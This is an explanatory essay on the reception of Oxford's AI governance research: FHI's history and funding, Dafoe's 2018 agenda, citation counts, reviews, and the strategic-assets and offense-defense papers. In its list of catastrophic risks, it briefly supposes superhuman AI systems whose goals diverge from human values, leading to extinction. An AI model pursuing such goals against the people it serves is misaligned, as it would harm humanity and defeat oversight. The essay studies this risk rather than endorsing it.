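# How political scientists, AI ethics researchers and policymakers received Oxford's AI governance research

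## What did the Oxford program publish, and what did it mean by AI governance?

The Governance of AI Program (the Oxford program) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied how governments, companies and international bodies could manage the arrival of much more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The political scientist Allan Dafoe started it in 2017 inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. The group took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 and left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

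Political scientists, AI ethics researchers and policymakers all had reason to notice the Oxford program's work, but some of them disliked it. Some of their objections concern Dafoe's group itself. Others concern FHI or the wider movements around it.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin, the benefactor of what is now the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, admits that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is not unbiased. In the early years Bostrom had three salaried researchers, who worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as ways to improve thinking. Around 2010 they turned to catastrophes and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Just before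 the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A never-ending world dictatorship would count as such a loss, even if everyone survived. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all important tasks.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom had published one argument for it in 2003, before FHI existed. He argued that a spacefaring civilization could use the universe's vast resources to create good lives. For utilitarians, who add up value across all people and times, every year of delay in using those resources is a loss. But delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than hurrying. This conclusion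 depends heavily on adding up value in that way. Sandberg also gives a less demanding argument, which assumes only that the wellbeing of future people matters as much as that of people alive now.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most good per unit of money or time. It took shape in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill. In an early paper, Ord showed that health programs in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and FHI took from them the habit of choosing topics by asking where its own effort would make the greatest difference.

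### Dafoe's group and its funders

Before turning to AI, Dafoe studied the decline of war, reputation and honor as motives for fighting, and provocation in crises (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). In 2016 he formed a research group at Yale on the global politics of AI, which GovAI considers its first predecessor.

FHI wanted him because its researchers saw a gap in their work on AI safety, the technical effort to keep increasingly capable systems reliable and under human control. They had concluded that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because someone would still have to make sure developers used it. The Oxford program, GovAI, became FHI's largest team. It had five full-time researchers at the end of 2018. By 2020 it had nine, along with 21 affiliates and collaborators, many of them at other universities, think tanks and AI companies.

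Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that the foundation Good Ventures ran until 2017. Good Ventures' *Yale University* (2017) records two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. He was to do part of this research at FHI. Open Philanthropy later gave Oxford £323,646 for the same work. It also made a general grant to FHI in 2017, £1.6 million by Sandberg's figures, which paid for part of the governance program. In explaining that grant, Open Philanthropy mentioned its "interest in growing and empowering the effective altruism community".

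The largest award came in 2018 and went to FHI as a whole. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) put it at up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives the total as up to £13.4 million over three years and lists the governance program among the grant's main purposes. Part of the money depended on FHI's success in hiring. Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million when it last updated the amount, in January 2021. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and then froze hiring altogether.

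Other funders gave less. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes a $276,000 grant, which the Oxford group had received by 2018, for work on Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI firms, the verification of agreements and the strategic properties of AI systems. The Leverhulme Trust, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the European Research Council also contributed. So the program had backers outside effective altruism, but it could hardly have grown as it did without effective altruist money.

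GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* attributes the group's departure from Oxford to Dafoe's new job. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had offered him a senior post, and the university would not let him hold both positions. The group's status as an Oxford center depended on his position there. Sandberg writes that the group left to escape the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy. GovAI's announcement also mentions lower administrative overhead as an attraction, so the two accounts are compatible. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the separation to June 2021. The relaunched GovAI kept its mission, worked in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was led by Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group. Dafoe went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*.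 FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with the philosophy faculty.

### The 2018 agenda

The program's founding statement is *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a 53-page report that Dafoe first drafted in July 2017 and released in August 2018. It defines the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", with attention to politics, economics, military affairs and ethics. For Dafoe, AI governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, while AI safety deals with how engineers build it.

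Dafoe uses "advanced" for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018, though not necessarily machines with the full range of human abilities. Read strictly, the word excludes the ordinary software of 2018 from the field of AI governance, or includes it only as a preview of more capable systems. Open Philanthropy left the word out of its own definition in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

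Dafoe recommended a focus on "transformative" AI, by which he meant advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Some writers reserved the term for upheavals on the scale of the industrial revolution, and others applied it to the reorganization of a single industry. Dafoe chose a definition between the two. He reasoned in a footnote that a broad concept would let his colleagues learn from and contribute to the wider conversation about AI, most of which was not about revolutions, but might also distract them from the largest impacts.

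He names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Advanced AI could make totalitarian rule robust. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to elites and leaders.
- It could bring on a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one, by rewarding whoever strikes first, by upsetting the balance of power, or by speeding up a crisis beyond what humans can manage.
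- Developers could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values, with extinction or another permanent loss as the result.
- Even without any such disaster, competition could wear values away. Each actor gives up a little more of what it finally cares about in order to keep up with the others.

Much of the program's work concerned risks that do not depend on superintelligence. Only the risk from misaligned systems requires machines that outperform humans in every area. Dafoe says that political dynamics could end in catastrophe before AI reaches human level. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he argued that extreme risks could follow even from the technology of 2018, given more data, sensors and computing power. His examples included mass unemployment, universal surveillance, robots that would fire on protesters when soldiers refuse, and satellites and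 sensors that could find the missile submarines on which nuclear deterrence relies.

Dafoe sees all four risks as externalities, meaning that the harm falls on people other than those who cause it, across borders and generations. He therefore thinks that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. He acknowledges that adequate safety may require centralized control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, and he asks how such institutions could avoid totalitarian capture.

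Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and compares them to aspects of building a city. The technical landscape is like the strength and price of steel, AI politics is like the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance is like the master plan.

In the technical cluster, researchers would map what AI might become able to do, forecast when, and estimate how much reliable safety would add to the cost of developing a system. That cost matters politically. If safety adds 1–10%, ordinary institutions can probably cope, but if it adds more than 100%, companies and states will be strongly tempted to skip it, and the remedies may have to be drastic. Dafoe lists both possibilities, several in between, and "we don't know".

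AI politics is the most detailed of the political parts, and it reflects Dafoe's training. It covers domestic politics (inequality, surveillance, repression, job loss, public opinion), the international economy (a few dominant firms, governments that protect national champions) and international security, which he thinks may be the most important. Here he develops the idea of race dynamics, in which firms or states cut safety to be first. He reasons that deploying very powerful systems safely probably takes a great deal of caution, which takes time, and that when being ahead brings large gains, each competitor has reason to be less cautious than all of them together would want. Dafoe treats this as a hypothesis to model and test, and asks, for example, whether races really are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. He also told Wiblin and Harris that just talking about an arms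 race can make one more likely.

He then sets out possible ways to avoid or end a race. An international agency could set safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger body could also verify compliance and authorize sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. An even stronger one could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would be an international authority that develops the most dangerous AI and holds a monopoly on it, modeled on 1940s proposals for atomic energy.

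Ideal governance is the study of what people would build together if they could cooperate. It covers which values they share, which institutions could serve those values, and what vision might persuade rivals to stop competing. Dafoe calls it the least developed cluster. He advises his colleagues to learn from political scientists and recruit them rather than try to reinvent good governance.

Dafoe writes in the preface that his focus on extreme risks does not necessarily mean that they are probable or the most important. He focuses on them because he is writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritize extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists. He is unusually candid about his audience, which makes the agenda harder to criticize as a claim about what matters most about AI. But in the abstract he says that the consequences of AI could plausibly "dwarf other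 global concerns", and in the introduction he suggests that AI may be the most important global issue of the century. These statements are in tension with the preface, and a reader could fairly take away either message.

### What the group published, 2018–2020

The group's output was more varied than the agenda would lead one to expect. GovAI reported more than ten pieces of research for 2018. For 2019 GovAI listed a major report, nine academic publications and four op-eds, and for 2020 the count was two major reports, 15 academic publications and five op-eds or blog posts. The main types, with examples, were these:

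- Long reports for a general audience, on security, China and public opinion: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and *US Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).
- Journal articles, mostly on forecasting and international relations: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) and *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, which *Security Studies* had accepted by 2020.
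- Papers for a computer science conference on AI, ethics and society, on profit-sharing, publication norms and international institutions: *The Windfall Clause*, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (all 2020).
- Technical reports on law and regulation: *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) and *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020).
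- Op-eds in the policy press: *Thinking about Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019).
- Posts for effective altruists: *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020).

The group also compiled syllabi on AI and international security and on AI and China, and answered government consultations. In 2020 it helped write a guide for machine learning researchers who had to describe the social impact of their papers.

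Adding up the annual figures would count some works twice. Five of the conference papers appear in the lists for both 2019 and 2020, and Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* appears once as a manuscript and once as an article. The lists also include much work by other people. For example, OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), and nine of its 59 authors were GovAI researchers or affiliates. Some entries are not about AI, such as *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), on women's votes and war. Any judgment about the program's influence therefore depends on which of these works one credits to it.

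The program's members did not agree about everything. In a 2020 interview, Garfinkel argued that the classic argument that AI could cause catastrophic accidents often relies on vaguely defined abstractions and toy thought experiments, though he still thought work on AI safety and governance was very valuable.

### Three audiences and their own concerns

None of the three audiences quite matched the readership Dafoe named in his preface, and each already had its own work under way.

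Scholars of international relations did the work closest to the Oxford agenda, on recognizably the same topics but over a shorter time horizon. Dafoe's recommended reading on near-term security gives a fair picture of what they were studying around 2018. Michael Horowitz was writing on AI and the balance of power, and Paul Scharre on autonomous weapons in *Army of None*. At the think tank RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn were studying how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. Dafoe described many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of the problems posed by transformative AI, worth studying partly because early solutions could set precedents, whereas a security scholar might well have thought autonomous weapons worth studying for their own sake.

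AI ethics researchers were mainly concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and present harms, meaning the damage that deployed systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Computer scientists among them were trying to define mathematically what it means for an algorithm to treat groups equally. In a notorious case of the time, Google's photo service labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label. Dafoe also cites this case, but as an example of a local patch that will not generalize to more capable systems. An ethics researcher would more likely have started with the people in the photographs. Dafoe's table of contents has headings for inequality, surveillance and repression, but none for discrimination. He also wrote that scholarly attention to the AI revolution remained negligible, which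 is defensible only if work on present harms does not count.

Policy practitioners, including civil servants, parliamentary staff and members of standards bodies, were writing their first strategies and rules for AI. Canada had a national strategy, and the Chinese government had made AI a top priority. American officials were considering export controls, and in 2019 they asked for advice on federal involvement in technical standards, which two international bodies were already drafting. The European Commission consulted on a white paper on AI in 2020. The Oxford program had early contact with policymakers. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of a European Parliament subcommittee in 2018, and his colleague Jeffrey Ding testified to the US Congress about China in 2019. But officials mostly needed advice on rules for systems that already existed. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it acknowledged that most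 of its work until then had been "fairly foundational", and that its research with concrete advice for policymakers had increased only in the previous year or two.

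## How much did political science and AI ethics cite the work?

Political scientists have cited the Oxford program's work fairly often, but mostly in passing. Four prominent reviews of AI governance omit the program's most-cited publication, a forecasting survey. The evidence for AI ethics is weaker because the largest study of that field measures co-authorship rather than citations.

### Citation counts

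Rankless (2026), a website that compares scholars' citation records, lists 51 papers and about 9,700 citations for Dafoe. Its data come from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. Rankless also gives a stricter count of about 2,300 "indexed" citations, which come from papers that have themselves been cited. On that measure, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale has about 3,400 and the political scientist Helen Margetts about 4,000, both from longer lists of papers. So Dafoe is well cited among people who study technology and society, though not exceptionally so.

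| Work | Where it appeared | Indexed citations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) | Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research | 330 |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research | 45 |
| *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021) | Security Studies | 23 |
| *The Suffragist Peace* (2020), not about AI | International Organization | 17 |
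| *Engines of Power* (2023), after the group left Oxford | European Journal of International Security | 9 |
| *Global Politics and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | Journal of International Affairs | 5 |
| *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) | Preprint | 3 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of AI researchers on when they expected machines to outperform people. It has about three times as many citations as all the other AI papers that Rankless lists for Dafoe combined. It appeared in a computer science journal, and people can cite its forecasts of human-level AI without being interested in governance. The three AI articles in international relations journals have 37 citations in total, about as many as the 35 for a 2015 article on mobile phones and political conflict that Dafoe wrote with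 Jason Lyall.

The 20 papers that Rankless itemizes for Dafoe do not include three of the best-known works, so his profile doesn't show how often scholars cite them. Two are the 2018 agenda and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had many authors besides Dafoe. The third is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of competition between AI developers. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote it at FHI without Dafoe, before the Oxford program existed.

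### What the counts miss

Databases built around journals and conferences cover institute reports poorly, and the Oxford group put much of its most ambitious work into reports. Rankless carries a warning about incomplete records. The count of three citations for the group's survey of American public opinion is implausibly low, most likely because most authors cited a different version. Google Scholar covers reports more fully, and Dafoe's personal website links to a separate Google Scholar page for GovAI.

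Dafoe also restated his ideas several times. His website recommends the 2018 agenda alongside a 2020 post for effective altruists and a 2022 chapter in an Oxford handbook. Someone citing him for a general account of AI governance could cite any of the three, so the agenda's citation count would understate its reach. Errors in reference lists lose a few more citations. One of the reviews discussed below lists Nick Bostrom as "B. Bostrom".

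Other distortions instead overstate independent interest in the work. Rankless counts a citation by Dafoe or a close colleague like any other. Many of the group's affiliates and collaborators worked at other universities, so some of its self-citation would look independent to anyone who checked only where the authors worked. It is unclear how much of this self-citation there was.

The larger problem is that Dafoe had a career before AI. Rankless lists 20 of his papers, with 912 indexed citations in total. A little under half of those citations are to papers on AI, and the share falls to about 19% if the forecasting survey is excluded. His second most-cited paper on the list, with 206 citations, is about the design of survey experiments. Others are about statistical tests, data sharing, the causes of peace and fig wasps. Dafoe's 9,700 citations are therefore a very poor measure of interest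 in the governance program.

### Four reviews of AI governance

A raw count also gives every citation equal weight, whether the author builds on the work or only lists it alongside others. Review articles are a better guide to what scholars used the Oxford work for, because their authors have to decide which publications matter to the field.

Four reviews make a small but reasonable sample. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021) and *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) introduce special issues of public policy journals. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research agenda for political scientists and political philosophers. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether the world needs a new international body for AI.

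The table counts everything members of Dafoe's group wrote before the group left Oxford in 2021, including works with outside co-authors. It excludes FHI publications that the group did not contribute to.

| Review | Citations of the 2018 agenda | Other works by the group | What the group's works support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taeihagh | 1 | 3 | Flexible regulation, public awareness of AI governance, centralization of international rules |
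| Büthe and colleagues | 0 | 1 | The observation that scholars have begun to study AI in world politics |
| Tallberg and colleagues | 4 | 7 | Race dynamics, winners and losers, Chinese strategy, lessons from nuclear weapons, centralization |
| Roberts and colleagues | 0 | 2 | The purpose of technical standards, the costs and benefits of centralization |

These numbers are small. Tallberg and colleagues list about 150 references, and eight are to the group's work. Büthe and colleagues list about as many, and only one is to the group's work, or two counting a report that GovAI published in 2022 as an independent organization. None of the four reviews cites the forecasting survey or *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

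*Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), an article on whether a central institution should govern AI internationally, appears most widely. Three of the four reviews cite it, while two cite the agenda. Peter Cihon, who belonged to Dafoe's group, wrote the article with Matthijs Maas of Copenhagen and Luke Kemp of Cambridge, so it was only partly Oxford's work.

It is also one of the few works that the reviewers use in an argument. Roberts and colleagues cite it in four footnotes. They draw on it to argue that a central agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have a brittle mandate, and that a looser network of institutions could adapt better as the technology changes. They also cite it for a drawback of the looser network: poorly funded civil society groups cannot attend every forum. They recommend strengthening existing institutions. Research from the Oxford group's own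 circle therefore helped them argue against the kind of powerful central body that Dafoe had included among his options in 2018.

#### How they used the agenda

Tallberg and colleagues first mention the agenda as one of three "earlier calls for research on AI governance in general", and say they complement these calls by concentrating on the global level. This undersells the agenda, since Dafoe also covered the global level, including international security and international institutions.

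Their second use of Dafoe's work is the most substantial. Citing only him, they write that competition like the nuclear race of the 20th century might lead international actors to overlook safety. Dafoe also presented this as a possibility. They cite him again, alongside the security scholar Michael Horowitz, for the unremarkable point that rules for AI can benefit some actors at the expense of others.

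The remaining citation is mildly critical. Tallberg and colleagues contrast two ways of judging global AI governance. An outcome-based analysis starts from a danger or promise of AI and looks for arrangements that would avoid the danger or achieve the promise. A procedure-based analysis gives more weight to how people make the rules, especially whether those affected have a say. Tallberg and colleagues name Dafoe's agenda as an example of the outcome-based approach, which they consider dominant, and warn that this approach can miss important features of the process. The classification seems fair, because Dafoe began with four sources of catastrophe and asked which institutions would help. Even his worry about abuse of those institutions was about a bad outcome, totalitarian capture.

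Taeihagh's single citation is harder to explain. He lists Dafoe among authors who call for adaptive and hybrid governance, in which officials revise regulation as they learn and share responsibility for it with private actors, and governments play a smaller role. Dafoe is an odd example of support for a smaller government role, because his options include an international authority with a monopoly on the most dangerous AI. Taeihagh also restricts his article and the special issue to "narrow AI", systems that perform specific tasks in limited domains. He could therefore use only the parts of Dafoe's agenda that did not depend on advanced AI, which excluded most of its distinctive content.

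The reviewers also did not cite work by the group that dealt directly with points they made. Büthe and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons might shift the balance between offense and defense, and cite a 2019 article by Amandeep Gill, but not Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, published the same year. Tallberg and colleagues mention proposals to share AI developers' profits more widely and cite other authors, but not the group's *The Windfall Clause*, which is on that subject. These omissions need not reflect a judgment of quality, but scholars who saw the Oxford group as central to their field would probably have thought of these papers.

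Uptake may have been low partly because the subject had changed. When Dafoe wrote the agenda, there were few international rules on AI to study. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues report that national authorities launched 154 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and international organizations 166. By 2022, political scientists could describe and compare existing institutions, so they had less need for a list of questions about future ones.

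#### Did Oxford authors "categorically reject AI"?

Büthe and colleagues cite several FHI authors but misdescribe their views. In a survey of attitudes to AI, they write that some authors "categorically reject AI as exceedingly disruptive". Three of the four works they cite for this have an author from FHI: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2015 report by Armstrong and Dennis Pamlin on threats to civilization, and *Racing to the Precipice*. They do not mention Dafoe's group here, so their criticism is of the institute.

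The agenda is still a good test of it, because Dafoe worked in the same institute and took the danger of misaligned superintelligence seriously. In his abstract, Dafoe calls the opportunities of AI "tremendous" and lists advances in medicine, transportation, energy, education, science, economic growth and environmental sustainability. He also assumes, in defining the field, that there will be a transition to advanced AI. The label fits Bostrom no better, since in his 2003 argument he counts delay itself as a loss.

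The strongest support for Büthe and colleagues' claim is that Dafoe was willing to consider drastic restrictions on AI projects. But he thought these might be necessary to develop AI safely, which someone who categorically rejected AI would not want to do.

The mistake affects the rest of their argument. A few pages later they conclude that the key question for public policy is how to govern AI, rather than whether to accept or reject it. That was Dafoe's question too. Because they count FHI's authors among the rejectionists and leave out the agenda, their readers would not learn that a group inside FHI had spent about four years on it. (They do have a real disagreement with Oxford over timing, since they endorse the view that it is premature to worry about governing artificial general intelligence.)

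#### "Mainly descriptive or policy-oriented"

Tallberg and colleagues make a more serious complaint, that research on global AI governance is "mainly descriptive or policy-oriented". They want scholars to explain why states and companies create the institutions they do, using established theories about power, interests and ideas. They also want philosophers to work out what justice and democracy require of those institutions.

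Tallberg and colleagues aim this criticism at the literature as a whole, not at Oxford in particular. It fits some of the group's output well, such as the reports on technical standards and antitrust, but it fits *The Logic of Strategic Assets* badly because that is a theoretical article in a leading security journal. They do not cite that article. They do cite the group's historical research, mainly in their discussion of power, where they treat a paper by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe on nuclear weapons as a model that others could extend to further cases.

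In the agenda, Dafoe mostly posed questions and suggested hypotheses, without offering a descriptive account or contributing to theory. Political scientists could reasonably treat it as the start of a research program and wait for the results. GovAI considered most of its early work foundational, so its research may have been too abstract for officials but not theoretical enough for some academic political scientists. That would help explain why so many citations of it are brief.

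### AI ethics

The reviews also contain a little evidence about AI ethics. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the 2024 policy paper, are prominent philosophers of digital ethics. They and their co-authors used the Oxford group's work on institutions but ignored its agenda. Tallberg and colleagues list a chapter by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on superintelligent AI among their examples of "AI ethics", a classification that would surprise many researchers on algorithmic fairness.

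The most systematic evidence on relations between AI ethics and neighboring fields comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly do not work together. The paper did not study the Oxford program.

They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in 12 conferences and other venues in machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They then searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. In a test on papers with known subjects, keywords alone wrongly classified 41% of the unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was neither. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

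Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, which were 9.5% of the total. They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with a single paper in the collection. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, compared with roughly half if authors had paired up at random.

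The separation is probably real, but it is less stark than that number suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were randomly shuffled. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from elsewhere in their own field. With chains of seven, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

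They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was 52.9% in the network with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few people in the network collaborating a great deal, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

Co-authorship is an imperfect proxy for reception. An ethics researcher can read a safety paper, borrow from it or attack it without ever meeting its authors, and hostile citations are an important part of the Oxford program's reception. People also choose co-authors for reasons unrelated to their opinion of a field, such as a shared laboratory or supervisor. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal of intellectual influence, but they say their result measures social and institutional separation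 and does not rule out an exchange of ideas.

The study has further gaps when applied to the Oxford program. Most of the period it covers falls after the group left the university in 2021. It also excludes journals and institute reports, where the group published the agenda, its long reports and its work on international relations. Most of the group's work that the study could have included was written for the conference on AI, ethics and society.

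Even those papers would be hard to interpret, because Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on their list of ethics keywords, and "AI arms race", "AI misuse" and "existential risk" on their safety list. A paper that used only the first two terms would count as pure ethics, whoever wrote it. A paper on AI governance and arms races, a typical subject for the Oxford group, would count as mixed, and its authors would appear to stand between the two fields even if no ethics researcher had read their work.

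## Which of its arguments entered international relations research?

Members of the Oxford program brought four substantial arguments to scholars of international relations. Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe wrote about which technologies count as strategic, and Garfinkel and Dafoe about whether growing military investment helps attackers or defenders. Established security journals published both papers. Ding also developed a theory of how technology makes great powers rise, which he turned into a prize-winning book after leaving Oxford. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the first plans for international control of nuclear weapons. GovAI published their study as a working paper, but reviewers of the field have used it more than they have used either journal article.

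### What makes a technology strategic

Governments call a technology "strategic" when they want to subsidize it or keep it from a rival, but they seldom say what the word means. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reserve it for assets that need attention from the top of the state, because firms and individual military services would not look after the national interest if left to themselves. They sum this up in a formula:

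strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that decision-makers tend to ignore because it falls on others. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or hurts one nation and not its rivals, rather than state ownership.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Armies need machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so there is no externality for the state to correct. Basic medical research has large externalities, but its benefits spread to rivals too. Ding and Dafoe therefore disagree with an older school of thought, influential in American export controls, that treats goods as strategic if they are useful in war.

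They distinguish three sorts of externality:

- Cumulative: experience, scale or an early start keeps newcomers out. Chinese firms still trailed the leading makers of aircraft engines despite government support.
- Infrastructure: the asset raises productivity across the economy or the armed forces, and its maker captures only part of the gain. Railroads did this in the 19th century.
- Dependency: an adversary could cut off the supply. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and a British blockade kept them from German explosives factories.

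Oil scores high on every factor. Industry and navies ran on it, so it was important. In the years before 1941 Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and individual Japanese importers had little reason to weigh the danger to the whole country. When the Americans imposed an embargo, the damage fell on Japan and not on its enemy, so nationalization was high as well. Oil's externalities can also conflict, as they did when Churchill had to decide whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import the oil from far away.

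Advanced chips also show all three externalities. Few firms can afford the research and equipment, chips improve everything from machine tools to robots, and a small group of factories supplies both weapons makers and civilian industry. An oil embargo hurts quickly because countries burn so much oil that they can hardly stockpile it. A chip embargo would mainly hold back new systems, because chips last for years. Ding and Dafoe treat the two cases as alike, but this difference matters for policy.

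Ding and Dafoe illustrated the framework with American fears of Japan in the 1980s, when officials and industry groups drew up dozens of lists of critical technologies. Some entries were too broad. In 1986 the government designated all machine tools as strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although many standard models were available from several countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing America's dependence on Japan. Officials also overlooked a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets. The military discovered that a clothing company called Avtex was its only source of the fiber when Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing.

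These examples are instructive but a weak test of the framework. Ding and Dafoe count a decision as a mistake when it departs from their framework, so it is unsurprising that the framework would have avoided it. They admit they have not shown that states become richer or stronger by identifying strategic assets better. They also give no units for the formula's three factors, so it is best read as a checklist, and they describe its function as diagnostic.

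In "The Logic of Strategic Assets," Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe consider the infrastructure externality the most important one for AI, because AI could raise productivity in many industries while private investors would capture only part of the gain. They think officials were paying too much attention to dependency, especially China's need for foreign chips. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment, so export controls could hurt China. But the same controls would shift sales to European and Japanese competitors and weaken the American industry, whose lead depends on revenue.

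Connor Wright's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) introduced the article to AI ethics researchers with the message that AI "is not as strategic as you may think". This only partly matches what Ding and Dafoe concluded. They doubted that an advanced military could keep a large lead in applications built on open civilian research, such as image recognition, but they found all three externalities in AI and argued that strategists were concentrating on the wrong one.

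### Why more investment can help the attacker first

Scholars of war have long debated the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by each other and have more reason to strike first. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

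Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noticed that some of these definitions tacitly assume an attacker needs the same ratio of spending to the defender's at every level of investment. On that assumption, if $3 million of attacking forces can just beat $1 million of defending forces, $6 million can just beat $2 million. They saw no reason to expect this, and asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more.

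One of their two main models is about flaws in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the attacker can expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D) / N

The other model describes a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front. The attacker packs its troops as densely as possible at a few points and breaks through wherever it has more than, say, twice the defender's strength. The table applies both formulas to equal investments, with ten flaws in the software and ten points on the front. A unit of investment finds one flaw or fills one point on the front to its maximum troop density.

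| Investment by each side | Expected zero days | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

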